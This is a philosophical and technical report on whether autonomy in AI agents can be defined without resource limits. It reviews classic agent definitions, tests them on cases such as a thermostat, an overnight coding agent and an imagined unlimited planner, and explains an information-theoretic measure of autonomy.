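# Can autonomy in AI agents be defined without reference to resource limits?

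## What the question asks and how to test an answer

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals. In the broadest sense, which is enough to pose the question, an autonomous agent directs itself, meaning it controls its own goals or choices. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how researchers in artificial life and cognitive science used the word and found no commonly accepted definition, only a shared concern with self-governance. Some accounts of autonomy, or of the agency and intelligence that autonomy seems to need, include a resource limit, which is a bound on what the agent can use: computing power, memory, time, energy, money or permissions. Others mention no limit. The question is whether such limits are part of autonomy itself or only of the world in which every autonomous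 thing so far has had to operate.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model while its owner sleeps. As VentureBeat described the loop, the agent gets a training script and a fixed allowance of computing, typically five minutes on a graphics processor. It reads the code, guesses what might help (such as a different learning rate or a deeper network), edits the code, runs the training and checks the resulting error. It keeps the edit if the error fell; otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else. One overnight run included 126 experiments, which at five minutes each takes ten and a half hours. Fortune (2026) reported that in a two-day run the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. Those changes also cut the training time of a somewhat larger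 model by about a tenth.

Most people would call this agent autonomous. Karpathy's stated aim was research progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". But the agent works under a five-minute limit, and it is not obvious how that limit affects its autonomy. The limit may be only a working condition, in which case an agent with ten minutes would direct itself in the same way. Or it may matter a good deal, because scarce time forces the agent to pick which idea to try next, and that picking is what people have in mind when they call it autonomous. With unlimited computing, it could run every variant of the code and keep the best one.

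### From cities to machines

The Greek *autonomia* combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks used it mainly of cities. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state had autonomy if it had authority to make its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. *Autonomy* (2001), a short reference entry, notes an exception in Sophocles, whose chorus used the word to describe Antigone. The Greeks had a separate word, *autarkeia*, for self-sufficiency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle both tied the human ideal to self-sufficiency, and Aristotle made it an ingredient of happiness. A city could be autonomous without being self-sufficient, as Athens was when it made its own laws but ate imported grain.

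Early modern writers revived the political use and extended it to churches. Reformed churches claimed independence from Rome in religious matters, and *Stoic Autonomy* (2003) recounts that the disputants argued over this claim in the vocabulary of autonomy. Meanwhile, writers began to apply the idea to individuals, often without using the word. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century rationalists held that reason or conscience lets each individual find moral truths without church or state. John Locke held that everyone in the state of nature has equal authority to judge and punish. Jean-Jacques Rousseau equated freedom with obeying a law one has made for oneself. Immanuel Kant then made individuals their own lawgivers, and *Stoic Autonomy* describes them as "(finite) individual rational persons". The bracketed "finite" is an early hint of a limit in the history of the word "autonomy", though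 not obviously a limit on resources.

Engineers began applying the word to machines in the twentieth century. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, takes governance in machines to mean control, and gives the example of the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. Self-governance is then control over oneself, or over some relevant part of one's activity. But in robotics, "autonomy" again came to include self-sufficiency. When Rodney Brooks wrote of autonomous robots in 1991, he meant, as Froese and colleagues report, robots without a tether that carried all their energy and computing on board. Omicini, in *On Autonomy*, a set of university lectures, shows that the Oxford thesaurus also lists "self-sufficiency" under the same headword as "self-government".

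Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. They point out that a machine can have either one without the other. The distinction matters here because a definition of self-sufficiency can hardly avoid mentioning energy, supplies and help, whereas a definition of self-directedness might. The roboticist Tim Smithers had already complained that his field used the word "autonomy" loosely.

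### Four things a resource limit can be

"Resource limit" is no more precise than "autonomy". It covers at least four things, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the others.

A resource limit can mean a bound on the agent's own computing, memory and time. A chess player cannot examine every continuation before the clock runs out, so she looks at a few promising ones. Economists and computer scientists study this kind of choice as bounded rationality. Wheeler gives the example of a perfectly rational agent that may let a coin toss make a decision to meet a time constraint, deliberately giving up control to get a result it wants.

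A resource limit can also mean a need for energy, materials or help. Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, defines a nation's autonomy as the extent to which it controls what happens within its own borders. She says no nation has full autonomy, partly because other nations affect its costs and its access to resources. Such needs are independent of computing power, so an agent that could calculate without limit could still run out of electricity.

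There are also budgets and permissions that somebody else sets. In *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's AI models, Avilla (2026) observes that an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost, so a coding loop might keep retrying an unreliable test until morning. The remedy is a spending cap. The platform counts what the agent's work costs and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap, which the developer can raise, lower or remove. Permissions work similarly but don't involve money. Bradshaw and colleagues recall that NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely.

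Some budgets work only by influencing an agent's choices. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit of this kind. The developer gives the model a number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) for a whole task, and the model sees a running countdown, which it uses to prioritise its work and finish in an orderly way as the budget shrinks. One example allots 64,000 tokens to reviewing a body of code and proposing a plan for reorganising it. A spending cap, by contrast, can stop an agent that has taken no account of it. Anyone who claims that budgets matter to autonomy should say whether they mean limits imposed from outside or limits that work through the agent's choices.

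Finally, the limit may be on what an observer can predict. Some writers link autonomy to unpredictability. For instance, Omicini presents a US military planning document that treats the ability to pursue a goal in unpredictable situations as the special feature of autonomous systems. But predictability depends on the observer. An engineer with the source code and a fast computer may foresee what a passer-by cannot, so the limit can disappear when the observer changes, even if the agent stays the same. An agent can also deliberately make itself harder to predict. Wheeler mentions agents that randomise their behaviour so that a competitor cannot anticipate it.

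A single fact can belong under several of these headings. Karpathy's five minutes are a budget he set, but they also limit the agent's computing and its use of electricity. Removing the budget would not remove the other limits, since the processor would still have a finite speed and somebody would still have to power it.

### What a limit does in an account of autonomy

Even when two writers have the same limit in mind, they may give it different work to do. It can serve as:

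- a defining condition, as in Brooks's usage, where a robot that draws its power or computing through a cable is not autonomous;
- a cause or explanation, as when radio delay led NASA to give distant spacecraft control over their own actions;
- a sign, as when an agent drops its minor tasks while its token countdown runs low and an onlooker concludes that it manages itself;
- a unit of measurement, as when someone answers "how autonomous is it?" with "two days without help".

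NASA's Remote Agent Architecture shows why the reason for building an autonomous system should be kept separate from the definition of autonomy. It was software for unmanned craft exploring distant planets. Commands from Earth would have arrived too late for urgent problems or unexpected scientific opportunities, so the designers left people out of the control loop. The delay explains why the software was built, but it does not follow that autonomy consists in being far from help. The same software could still select the craft's actions in a hangar next to its engineers, where signals arrive at once, provided the engineers did not intervene.

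Similarly, a way of measuring autonomy can be mistaken for part of its definition. The height of a column of mercury measures temperature, but mercury isn't part of what "temperature" means. Hours of unattended work may be a good or poor measure of autonomy, but neither result would make hours part of the word's meaning. Signs of autonomy are an even weaker guide to its definition, because they can be absent for reasons unrelated to autonomy. For example, an agent with no countdown has nothing to pace itself against.

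### Necessary conditions and stipulations

A defining condition has to be necessary. A condition is necessary if the thing cannot exist or occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives oxygen as an example of a necessary condition for human life. On the traditional definition, being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

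The bells are part of the definition of a Cockney, but oxygen is not part of any usual definition of a human being; people need it because of how their bodies work. Energy seems to be necessary in the same way for anything physical that acts. "Every autonomous agent needs energy" could therefore be true, and even a law of nature, without energy being part of the definition of autonomy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. As a definition of George Washington, "the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else might have held the office first. Suppose someone defines an autonomous agent as one that directs itself and has finite resources. Every self-directing agent that anyone has met or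 built has had finite resources, so the added clause has no actual counterexample. Surveying real agents will therefore never show that the clause is unnecessary, because that would take a merely possible agent that is autonomous without finite resources.

All this assumes that a definition can be wrong, but a stipulative definition cannot be wrong in this way. It declares how a word will be used, without claiming that anyone has used it that way before. The encyclopedia's example is the invented word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. "Raimexes are rational" is then certain, and common usage is no objection to it. Autonomy can likewise be defined without resource limits by declaring that "autonomous" means "selects its own actions". This answer is useless, because someone else can as easily declare that the word means "selects its own actions on less than a kilowatt".

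The question becomes interesting again when a definition has to meet some standard. A descriptive definition has to fit existing usage. What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between description and stipulation, because it keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This has the strange consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair, but mathematicians accept it because the definition preserves the one fact they need: two pairs are identical exactly when their components match, in order. Technical definitions of autonomy are probably best read as explications too, but researchers do not agree on which fact they have to preserve.

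### The removal test

Because testing an answer requires possible cases, we can start with an agent that counts as autonomous and name one resource limit it is under. We then remove that limit, hold everything else about the agent fixed, and ask whether the agent is still autonomous.

If a resource limit is part of the definition of autonomy, then every possible autonomous agent must be under that limit. One possible case of an autonomous agent without the limit would therefore refute the definition. The limit could still be a cause of autonomy or a convenient measure of it.

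We can conclude less if the agent stops being autonomous when the limit is removed. The limit might be a defining condition, but it might also be necessary for some other reason. On the standard philosophical view, water is H₂O in every possible case, yet the word "water" does not mean "H₂O". Removing the limit may also have removed something else. Bryson describes a software architecture of hers from 1997 in which separate modules supply sensing, action and memory, while the plans that set priorities among them supply what she calls autonomy. If such a system had no bound on what it could do at once, some of its priorities would no longer make a difference. It is hard to say whether this change would remove only a limit or also part of the system's self-direction. Sometimes it is impossible to remove a limit while holding everything else fixed.

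A more general worry is that the test relies on intuition. When the limit is on thought itself, people must judge a being unlike any they have come across. Everyone learned the word "autonomous" from agents with limits. Someone who tries to picture a mind with unlimited computing power may well picture a very quick and clever one instead, and judge that. So confident judgments about such cases, in either direction, deserve some suspicion.

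Two precautions help a little. One is to check the wording of a definition separately from people's judgments about the case. Careful reading can often settle whether a written definition still applies once the limit is gone, without any intuitions about strange beings. The other is to relax the limit gradually, allowing the coding agent ten minutes per experiment, then an hour, then a week, and to watch whether anything relevant to self-direction changes. But the agent still has a finite budget at each step, so even a long series of unchanged results does not establish what would be true of an agent with no limit.

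### Five test cases

This report applies the test to five agents, three familiar and two less so, that differ in which limits they are under.

| Case | Own computing, memory and time | Energy, materials and help | Budgets and permissions | Prediction by an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost no computing or memory | Mains or battery power; occasional recalibration | Householder sets the temperature | Easy for anyone who knows the setting |
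| Coding agent | Finite processor speed and memory | Electricity and hardware from other people | Five minutes per experiment; perhaps a spending cap | Hard to foresee which edit comes next |
| Unlimited planner | No limit | Left open | Left open | Depends on the observer |
| Robot that finds its own fuel | Finite on-board processor | Needs fuel, and gets it by its own efforts | None, or few | Partial |
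| Adult human | Finite attention, memory and lifespan | Food, shelter, other people | Law, money, employers | Partial |

The thermostat is a useful test case because writers disagree about it. The computer scientist Stan Franklin, whom Froese and colleagues quote, put humans and thermostats in one class, as agents whose overriding concern is what to do next. Bradshaw and colleagues say it is both self-sufficient and self-directed at its one small task, but add that a household model would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Anyone whose definition counts the thermostat as autonomous has to decide whether to accept that result or treat it as a flaw in the definition.

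The coding agent is the overnight worker already described, with its allowance intact.

The unlimited planner is an imaginary agent that can evaluate every possible course of action without using any time or computation. Despite its name, only its thinking is unlimited. It may still need a power supply, and somebody may still forbid it to act, so a conclusion about the planner is only a conclusion about computing limits.

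The robot that finds its own fuel roams, tracks its reserves and looks for more fuel before they run out. It depends on energy as much as the coding agent does, but nobody delivers energy to the robot.

Most people learned the word "autonomy" as it applies to adult humans, and even there it can describe either a whole person or one part of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous persons in general, though some of them cannot control their smoking.

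## Definitions by outside control and by goals

In the mid-1990s, computer scientists who worked on "autonomous agents" often had to explain how an agent differed from any other program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions then in use and tested several of them on a payroll program. The program met the broadest definition, because every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

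Most of the people who wrote these definitions wanted to distinguish a new kind of software and had no stake in whether resource limits belong to autonomy. None of the five definitions discussed here mentions a limit on computing, energy or money, though some of the researchers discuss such limits elsewhere in the same work. In robotics and cognitive science at the time, however, "autonomous" often described an agent in the real world "without external energy", according to *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, a resource condition much like Brooks's.

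### Acting on an environment and sensing the result

Franklin and Graesser's own definition has five conditions. An autonomous agent:

- is situated in an environment and forms part of it;
- senses that environment;
- acts on it over time;
- pursues its own agenda;
- affects, by acting, what it will sense later.

Under the environment condition, whether a system is an agent depends on where it is. A robot with only visual sensors is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one. The agent must also sense and act by itself, without anyone feeding it input or interpreting its output. "Over time" means that the agent keeps running, whereas a payroll program runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. The agenda can come from evolution, as in animals, or from a designer, so "own" does not mean "self-chosen". The agent's actions must also affect what it senses later. A thermostat turns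 on the heating and then senses a warmer room, but a payroll program's output would not normally change its later input.

One program may be an agent while another that does the same task is not. An ordinary spell checker attached to a word processor is not an agent, but Franklin and Graesser think a spell checker that monitored a person's typing and corrected mistakes as they occurred might well be.

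One of their examples, Sumpy, suits the removal test. Sumpy is a software agent that moves around a computer's file system, compressing files, backing them up and sleeping when the machine is busy. With unlimited processing power and storage, there would be no need for it to sleep and no good reason to compress files. It would still sense the files, change them and sense the changes, following the agenda its designers gave it. It would therefore still meet the definition of an autonomous agent, even if its work might be rather pointless.

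### Acting without intervention

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, list four properties of agents: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. They define autonomy as operating without the direct intervention of humans or others and having some kind of control over one's actions and internal state. They cite Cristiano Castelfranchi for this definition. His own account treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and its environment or other agents.

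Wooldridge's later book chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, explains what control adds by comparing agents with the "objects" of object-oriented programming, which are bundles of data and procedures. Once a programmer makes an object's procedure public, other objects can run it at any time, and the object cannot prevent this. An agent instead receives a request and decides whether to comply.

The list includes a time requirement, but it applies to reactivity rather than autonomy. Reactive agents respond to changes "in a timely fashion", which sets a minimum speed. More computing power makes this speed easier to reach, and an unlimited planner would reach it most easily, at least as far as thinking is concerned.

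Wooldridge and Jennings discuss resource limits but do not include them in their autonomy condition. They describe logics of knowledge in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In such a logic, anyone who knew the basic axioms of arithmetic would also know Fermat's Last Theorem, which took some of the best mathematicians a very long time to prove. Many researchers thought this made the logics unsuitable for limited reasoners, and Wooldridge and Jennings add that "any real system is resource bounded". An agent that knew every consequence of its knowledge could still meet their autonomy condition, because it could act without intervention and control its own actions.

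In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. The agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to connect what it senses to what it does, in a way that successfully serves its goals. She contrasts this with older AI systems, where a human operator described a problem to the machine and then carried out its answer. An autonomous agent has to work out for itself which problem to tackle next.

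At one point Maes calls such a system "completely self-contained", but she explains the phrase in terms of monitoring the environment and choosing goals rather than self-sufficiency. She also includes memory and computing power among the characteristics that help to define a class of agent problems. A designer can then look for the simplest architecture that suits that class, so these resources affect the choice of design but not the meaning of "autonomous".

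### Experience in place of built-in knowledge

All of these definitions could apply to a machine whose maker specified every response. Russell and Norvig (1995) note in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* that "autonomous" had come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle". They use a stronger definition, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour.

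Russell and Norvig give the example of a clock whose owner will travel to Australia. If the manufacturer knew the date of the trip, it could build in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock would then behave very well, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. Russell and Norvig also have a practical reason for preferring experience, which is that behaviour based on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions are wrong. For example, a dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

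The unlimited planner is a harder case for this criterion. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that looks up each action in a table with an entry for every possible history of what it might have sensed. For chess alone, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. They conclude that the agent would have no autonomy, because the designer has already calculated all its actions. An unlimited planner could instantly fill in such a table by itself, and might then behave exactly like the table-driven agent.

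The planner's autonomy seems to depend on where its knowledge came from. If its designer told it everything about its environment, it is much like the clock. According to the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, an agent that knows its environment completely in advance need not perceive or learn, and simply acts correctly. If the planner instead started out ignorant and had to learn, it could be highly autonomous.

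Unlimited computing would not remove the need to learn, because it does not supply information. In Russell and Norvig's textbook example, a man sensibly crosses an empty street in Paris and dies when a cargo door falls off an airliner overhead. Even a planner with unlimited computing would have crossed if it could not see the door. Ignorance does matter to Russell and Norvig's criterion, since an agent whose designer had told it everything would have nothing to learn. But extra memory or processing power would not by itself fill this gap in the agent's initial knowledge.

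### Goals that come from within

For Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, the important thing is the source of an agent's goals. They build up to autonomy in three steps:

1. An **object** has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes. A coffee cup can hold liquid, and it is white and made of china.
2. An **agent** is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to be achieved. The cup becomes an agent when someone stores coffee in it. The goal is the drinker's, and nobody has to suppose that the cup wants anything.
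3. An **autonomous agent** is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can generate goals. Greed is a motivation, and it may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

The third step stops a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no place for goals to start, so some agents must generate their own. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, later gave a compact version that starts from an "entity" with four sets: attributes, actions it is capable of, goals and motivations. The definitions then amount to:

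- Object = an entity with *capableof* ≠ ∅
- Agent = an object with *goals* ≠ ∅
- AutonomousAgent = an agent with *motivations* ≠ ∅

Here ∅ is the empty set, so each line requires only that the set in question have something in it.

Luck and d'Inverno wrote the original framework in Z, a language for specifying software that uses elementary set theory. A definition in Z is a "schema", which declares its variables and then states any constraints on them, so it is easy to see what the definition requires. The schemas contain no variable for energy, memory or computing time. Z also represents the choice of action as a mathematical function, which takes the agent's motivations, goals, perceptions and environment and returns a set of actions. A mathematical function uses no time or memory. The unlimited planner therefore fits the framework as it stands, and anyone who wants to describe a real computer's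 limits has to add them.

Luck and d'Inverno mention "limited resources" once, in their account of perception, where they explain that such limits normally keep an agent from perceiving everything it could. They therefore make its actual perceptions a subset of its possible ones. But a subset can be the whole set, so an agent that perceived everything available to it would still satisfy the definition. Their coffee cup example shows that they allow the two sets to be identical, because the cup has no possible perceptions and no actual ones.

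The specification is formal, but it leaves "motivation" as a basic type with no internal structure, and Luck and d'Inverno don't say exactly how motivations produce goals. Many familiar motivations come from shortages, but an agent with other motivations can be autonomous without a resource limit. Luck and d'Inverno's example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, it may replace the goal of fitting a tyre with the goal of recharging. With an inexhaustible battery, it would never need to recharge, but it would still generate goals from achievement and so remain autonomous. A robot whose only motivation was hunger would never generate a goal if its battery were inexhaustible. Since an agent must have at least one goal, this robot would fail the formal definition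 unless someone else gave it one. Removing the energy limit would then end the robot's autonomy, but only by leaving it without goals.

### Three cases under five definitions

Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat and the payroll program themselves, and Wooldridge also accepted the thermostat. Most other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions as worded.

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Unlimited planner |
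|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Autonomous: it senses the room, heats it and senses the result | Not autonomous: it runs once, and its output does not normally affect its later input | Autonomous, if it keeps sensing and changing its environment in pursuit of an agenda |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Autonomous in a minimal way: nobody intervenes between the sensor and the heating | Not autonomous: it runs when and how others tell it to | Autonomous, if nobody else controls its actions |
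| Maes | Doubtful: its maker fixed the link between sensing and acting, and a room is hardly complex | Probably not: an operator supplies the data and uses the results | Autonomous, if it decides how to respond to a changing environment |
| Russell and Norvig | Not autonomous: it is in effect a lookup table with two entries | Not autonomous: it follows built-in rules and learns nothing | Depends on how much it learns and how much its designer told it |
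| Luck and d'Inverno | An agent, but not autonomous: it serves the householder's goal | An agent, but not autonomous: its goals come from people | Autonomous, if it has motivations that generate its goals |

The verdict on the payroll program under Maes's definition is the least certain. Franklin and Graesser considered a very similar definition of hers and could not tell whether it excluded the program. Every verdict on the planner is conditional, but none of the conditions concerns how much computing power it has, and an ordinary machine would have to meet them too.

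### Whether "situated" and "over time" bring in a limit

A critic could reply that these definitions imply resource limits without mentioning them. Anything situated in an environment is part of something larger, so it might seem bound to be limited. An agent that acts over time might also seem bound to have limited time. Maes herself infers that an agent in a dynamic environment has limited time to act.

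A part of something can be infinite. The even numbers are part of the whole numbers, and there are infinitely many of them. Similarly, an agent with infinite memory could be part of an infinite environment. Physics may well rule out such an agent, but that would not make finite memory part of the definition.

Being situated in an environment does not imply a need for energy either. Franklin and Graesser count as agents artificial-life creatures, which exist in simulated worlds inside a computer. The computer uses electricity, but it is not part of the creatures' environment, and nothing in that environment has to be used up.

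If an agent is a part of something larger, there does have to be something outside it, which may not behave as the agent needs it to. Wooldridge notes that in most reasonably complex domains an agent has at best partial control. A thermostat can switch on the heating and fail to warm the room because somebody left the door open. This doesn't imply that the agent's resources are limited, since the same thing would happen if the thermostat had a supercomputer inside.

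Being situated in an environment can limit even an unlimited planner, because the environment may contain things that react to the planner. Suppose someone builds a machine that reads the planner's forecast of what the machine will do and then does the opposite. Every forecast the planner makes about this machine will be wrong. But no additional resources would remove this limit, and the planner can still decide for itself what to do about the machine.

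Franklin and Graesser use the phrase "over time" to exclude programs that run once and stop. An agent that thinks instantly can still act on Monday and sense the result on Tuesday, and their definition allows it to run forever.

The critic has a better case against Maes, who defines agents as living in dynamic environments. Things change while they act, and opportunities pass. An unlimited planner would never miss an opportunity by thinking too slowly, but if it had a mechanical arm, the arm would still take time to move. If the environment changed only through the agent's own actions, Maes's definition would no longer apply, even if the agent connected sensing to acting exactly as before. Her account therefore includes some time pressure, but the pressure comes from her definition of an agent. To make an agent autonomous, she adds only that it decides for itself.

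### Whether the definitions admit too much

Another complaint is that any definition that counts a thermostat as autonomous must be too weak. Adding a resource limit would not exclude the thermostat, which has almost no computing power or memory and so would easily meet a requirement of finite resources.

Franklin and Graesser concede that their definition of an agent is probably too broad to be useful on its own. They suggest narrowing it by adding properties such as learning or mobility, just as mathematicians define a broad class of spaces and then study special kinds. The thermostat would still count as an autonomous agent, even though it does nothing interesting.

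Another solution is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Russell and Norvig's criterion already does this, and the thermostat scores about zero on it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a different scale, developed by Barber and Martin, which measures an agent's share in making decisions. An agent that decides alone is fully autonomous, one that decides jointly with others is less so, and one that only takes orders is not autonomous at all. Much practical work treats autonomy as independence, so an agent that needs more help has less autonomy.

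That kind of scale again measures autonomy by outside support. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept independence as a useful approximation of autonomy but deny that autonomy consists in it. If Michael needs a colleague's help to finish a paper he wants to write, he depends on the colleague, but the goal is still his own. Luck et al. hold that an agent either can generate goals or cannot. An agent with this ability can also adopt goals from others to further its own ends, so the colleague who agrees to help Michael remains autonomous too.

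Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, defines autonomy for one attribute at a time, such as an agent's ability to move or to copy itself. Sanchis thinks it is a mistake to apply the word to a whole agent. People do not fully control their internal states or even all their actions, so Wooldridge and Jennings's condition, read strictly, would exclude them, although nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy. In Sanchis's definition, an agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using that attribute, and can change the policy while running. "Nondeterministically" means that the same inputs may lead to different choices at different times.

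Sanchis built an agent that moved around a network of Linux computers, noting who was logged in on each one and emailing the results to its user. It had two policies for moving, a random jump and a circular tour. A deterministic component chose one of them, and then a random component either kept that choice, forced a random jump or cancelled the move, which ended the agent's run. Sanchis counts the agent as autonomous with regard to movement but not with regard to perception, where it had only one policy. By the same reasoning, an ordinary thermostat is not autonomous with regard to heating, because it has one fixed rule.

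The random component is questionable. Sanchis includes it so that the agent is not under anyone's command, and he argues that without it the agent would be a simple program. But Wheeler thinks the agent that tosses a coin to save time is giving up control. A random number inside the agent is arguably no more its own decision than an order from outside. The requirement also excludes an unlimited planner that always takes the best option, because the same inputs would always lead it to the same choice. Reducing the planner's computing power would not make it qualify, but giving it a random-number generator might.

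## Mathematical measures of autonomy

A definition in words can leave it unclear whether it assumes a resource limit, as Maes's "dynamic environment" did. A formula is easier to check because every quantity that affects the result has to appear in it. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) tentatively proposed one for autonomy in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* and remarked that such proposals were surprisingly rare. Their formula measures roughly how much a system's own state determines its next state, given what the environment has been doing.

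### Entropy and the formula

The formula uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, explain it with a coin. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, because everyone knows the result in advance. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. Eight equally likely outcomes give three bits.

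The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y, H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable. For example, a forecaster who has seen the satellite pictures may still learn something about tomorrow's weather from a barometer, and the conditional mutual information measures how much the barometer adds.

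Let S be the system's current state, S′ its next state and E the state of the environment. The autonomy score is then

A = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) gives the general version in full, with E covering the environment's last *m* states instead of just one. Albantakis explains that the measure combines the ideas that external factors do not control the system and that the system determines itself. H(S′ | E) is large when the environment alone does not determine what the system will do. Subtracting H(S′ | S, E) removes the part that the system's own state does not determine either.

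### Systems with one bit

The smallest interesting system has two states, 0 and 1. Suppose its current state is equally likely to be either, and the environment is a fair coin that somebody tosses afresh at each step, independently of the system. Different rules for the next state then give different scores:

| Rule for the next state | Uncertainty for someone who knows the environment | Uncertainty for someone who also knows the system's state | Score |
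|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Flip its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Keep its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Toss a fresh coin | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The copying system scores zero because the environment determines everything it does. The system that flips its own bit gets the highest possible score because its next state can be predicted completely from its current state and not at all from the environment. The system that tosses a fresh coin scores zero because neither the environment nor its own state determines what it does next. A fresh random choice of the kind that Sanchis required therefore adds nothing to the score. If the system stores the result of a toss, however, the stored bit becomes part of its state and can then earn a full bit.

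A system that keeps a bit unchanged scores as high as one that flips it, so a memory cell that nobody writes to gets the maximum score for its size. Bertschinger (2009), summarising the work for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Few people would call a memory cell autonomous, so a high score can't be sufficient for autonomy in the ordinary sense.

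A thermostat can score zero or above zero, depending on its design. Like the copying system, a thermostat whose heating depends only on the current temperature scores zero. Another common design switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and between those temperatures leaves it on or off as it was. At 20 degrees, the thermostat's own state determines whether it heats the room. It therefore scores above zero if E is the current temperature, though it cannot score more than one bit.

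### Memory as a ceiling

The one-bit ceiling is a case of a general rule. The system's own state cannot remove more uncertainty about the next state than there was to begin with, and that uncertainty is greatest when all the states are equally likely. For a system with N states,

I(S′; S | E) ≤ H(S′) ≤ log₂ N

Memory limits how high the score can go. A system with eight states can score at most three bits, and one with a million states just under 20. But the formula for the score does not include the number of states, N, so the score is defined without reference to this limit.

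The removal test gives the same answer. A system that starts at a random point on a ring of N states and moves one place round at each step, whatever the environment does, scores log₂ N, so doubling the number of states adds one bit. The system remains autonomous however large it gets. Albantakis applies the measures only to systems with finitely many states, but mutual information also exists for infinite systems. Its value may then be infinite, which would make it hard to compare two unlimited planners.

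Computing speed doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the probabilities of the states. Two chess programs that go through the same states with the same probabilities have the same score, even if one takes a microsecond per step and the other takes a year.

Energy affects the score only when the supply varies. A steady supply has zero entropy, so a robot on a power cable scores the same as an identical robot with a good battery. The robot on the cable is not autonomous as Brooks uses the word. If the current failed at random and each failure reset the flipping system to 0, the system's score would fall, because the environment would sometimes determine its state.

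Albantakis measured something close to this score in artificial agents that had to follow a path marked with turn symbols. The agents had small networks of on-off units that evolved through simulated mutation and selection. In the simplest version of the task, each symbol always meant the same turn. In two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so agents benefited from working them out and remembering them. She ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and analysed the 97 agents that completed every path. She used the last four readings of an agent's sensors in place of the environment, and found scores near zero in the simplest version and about one bit in the harder ones. The extra bit was probably the memory of which symbol meant which turn.

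These agents had at most four internal units and three motor units, which together have 128 possible states, so no agent could score above seven bits. They scored far below that, and agents with quite different networks scored about the same on the same task. The score seems to have depended on what the task required them to remember rather than on how much memory they had.

This score of one bit is problematic because the agents had learned the meaning of the symbols from their environment. Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the sensors' history. For example, someone with a long record of the room's temperature can see which of the thermostat's two switching temperatures it last crossed, and so knows whether the heating is on. More generally, if a deterministic system starts in a known state, a complete record of its inputs determines everything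 it does. A deterministic planner would then score zero, but so would a pocket calculator, so the planner's unlimited computing does not explain its score. Albantakis objects to discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from having to respond only to what is happening now.

### Cause, control and the edge of the system

The formula also has trouble when the system affects its environment. Suppose two lamps stand side by side, one on and one off, and they swap states every second. The left lamp may have a flasher that the right lamp copies a second later, or the reverse. A record of the two lamps would look the same either way.

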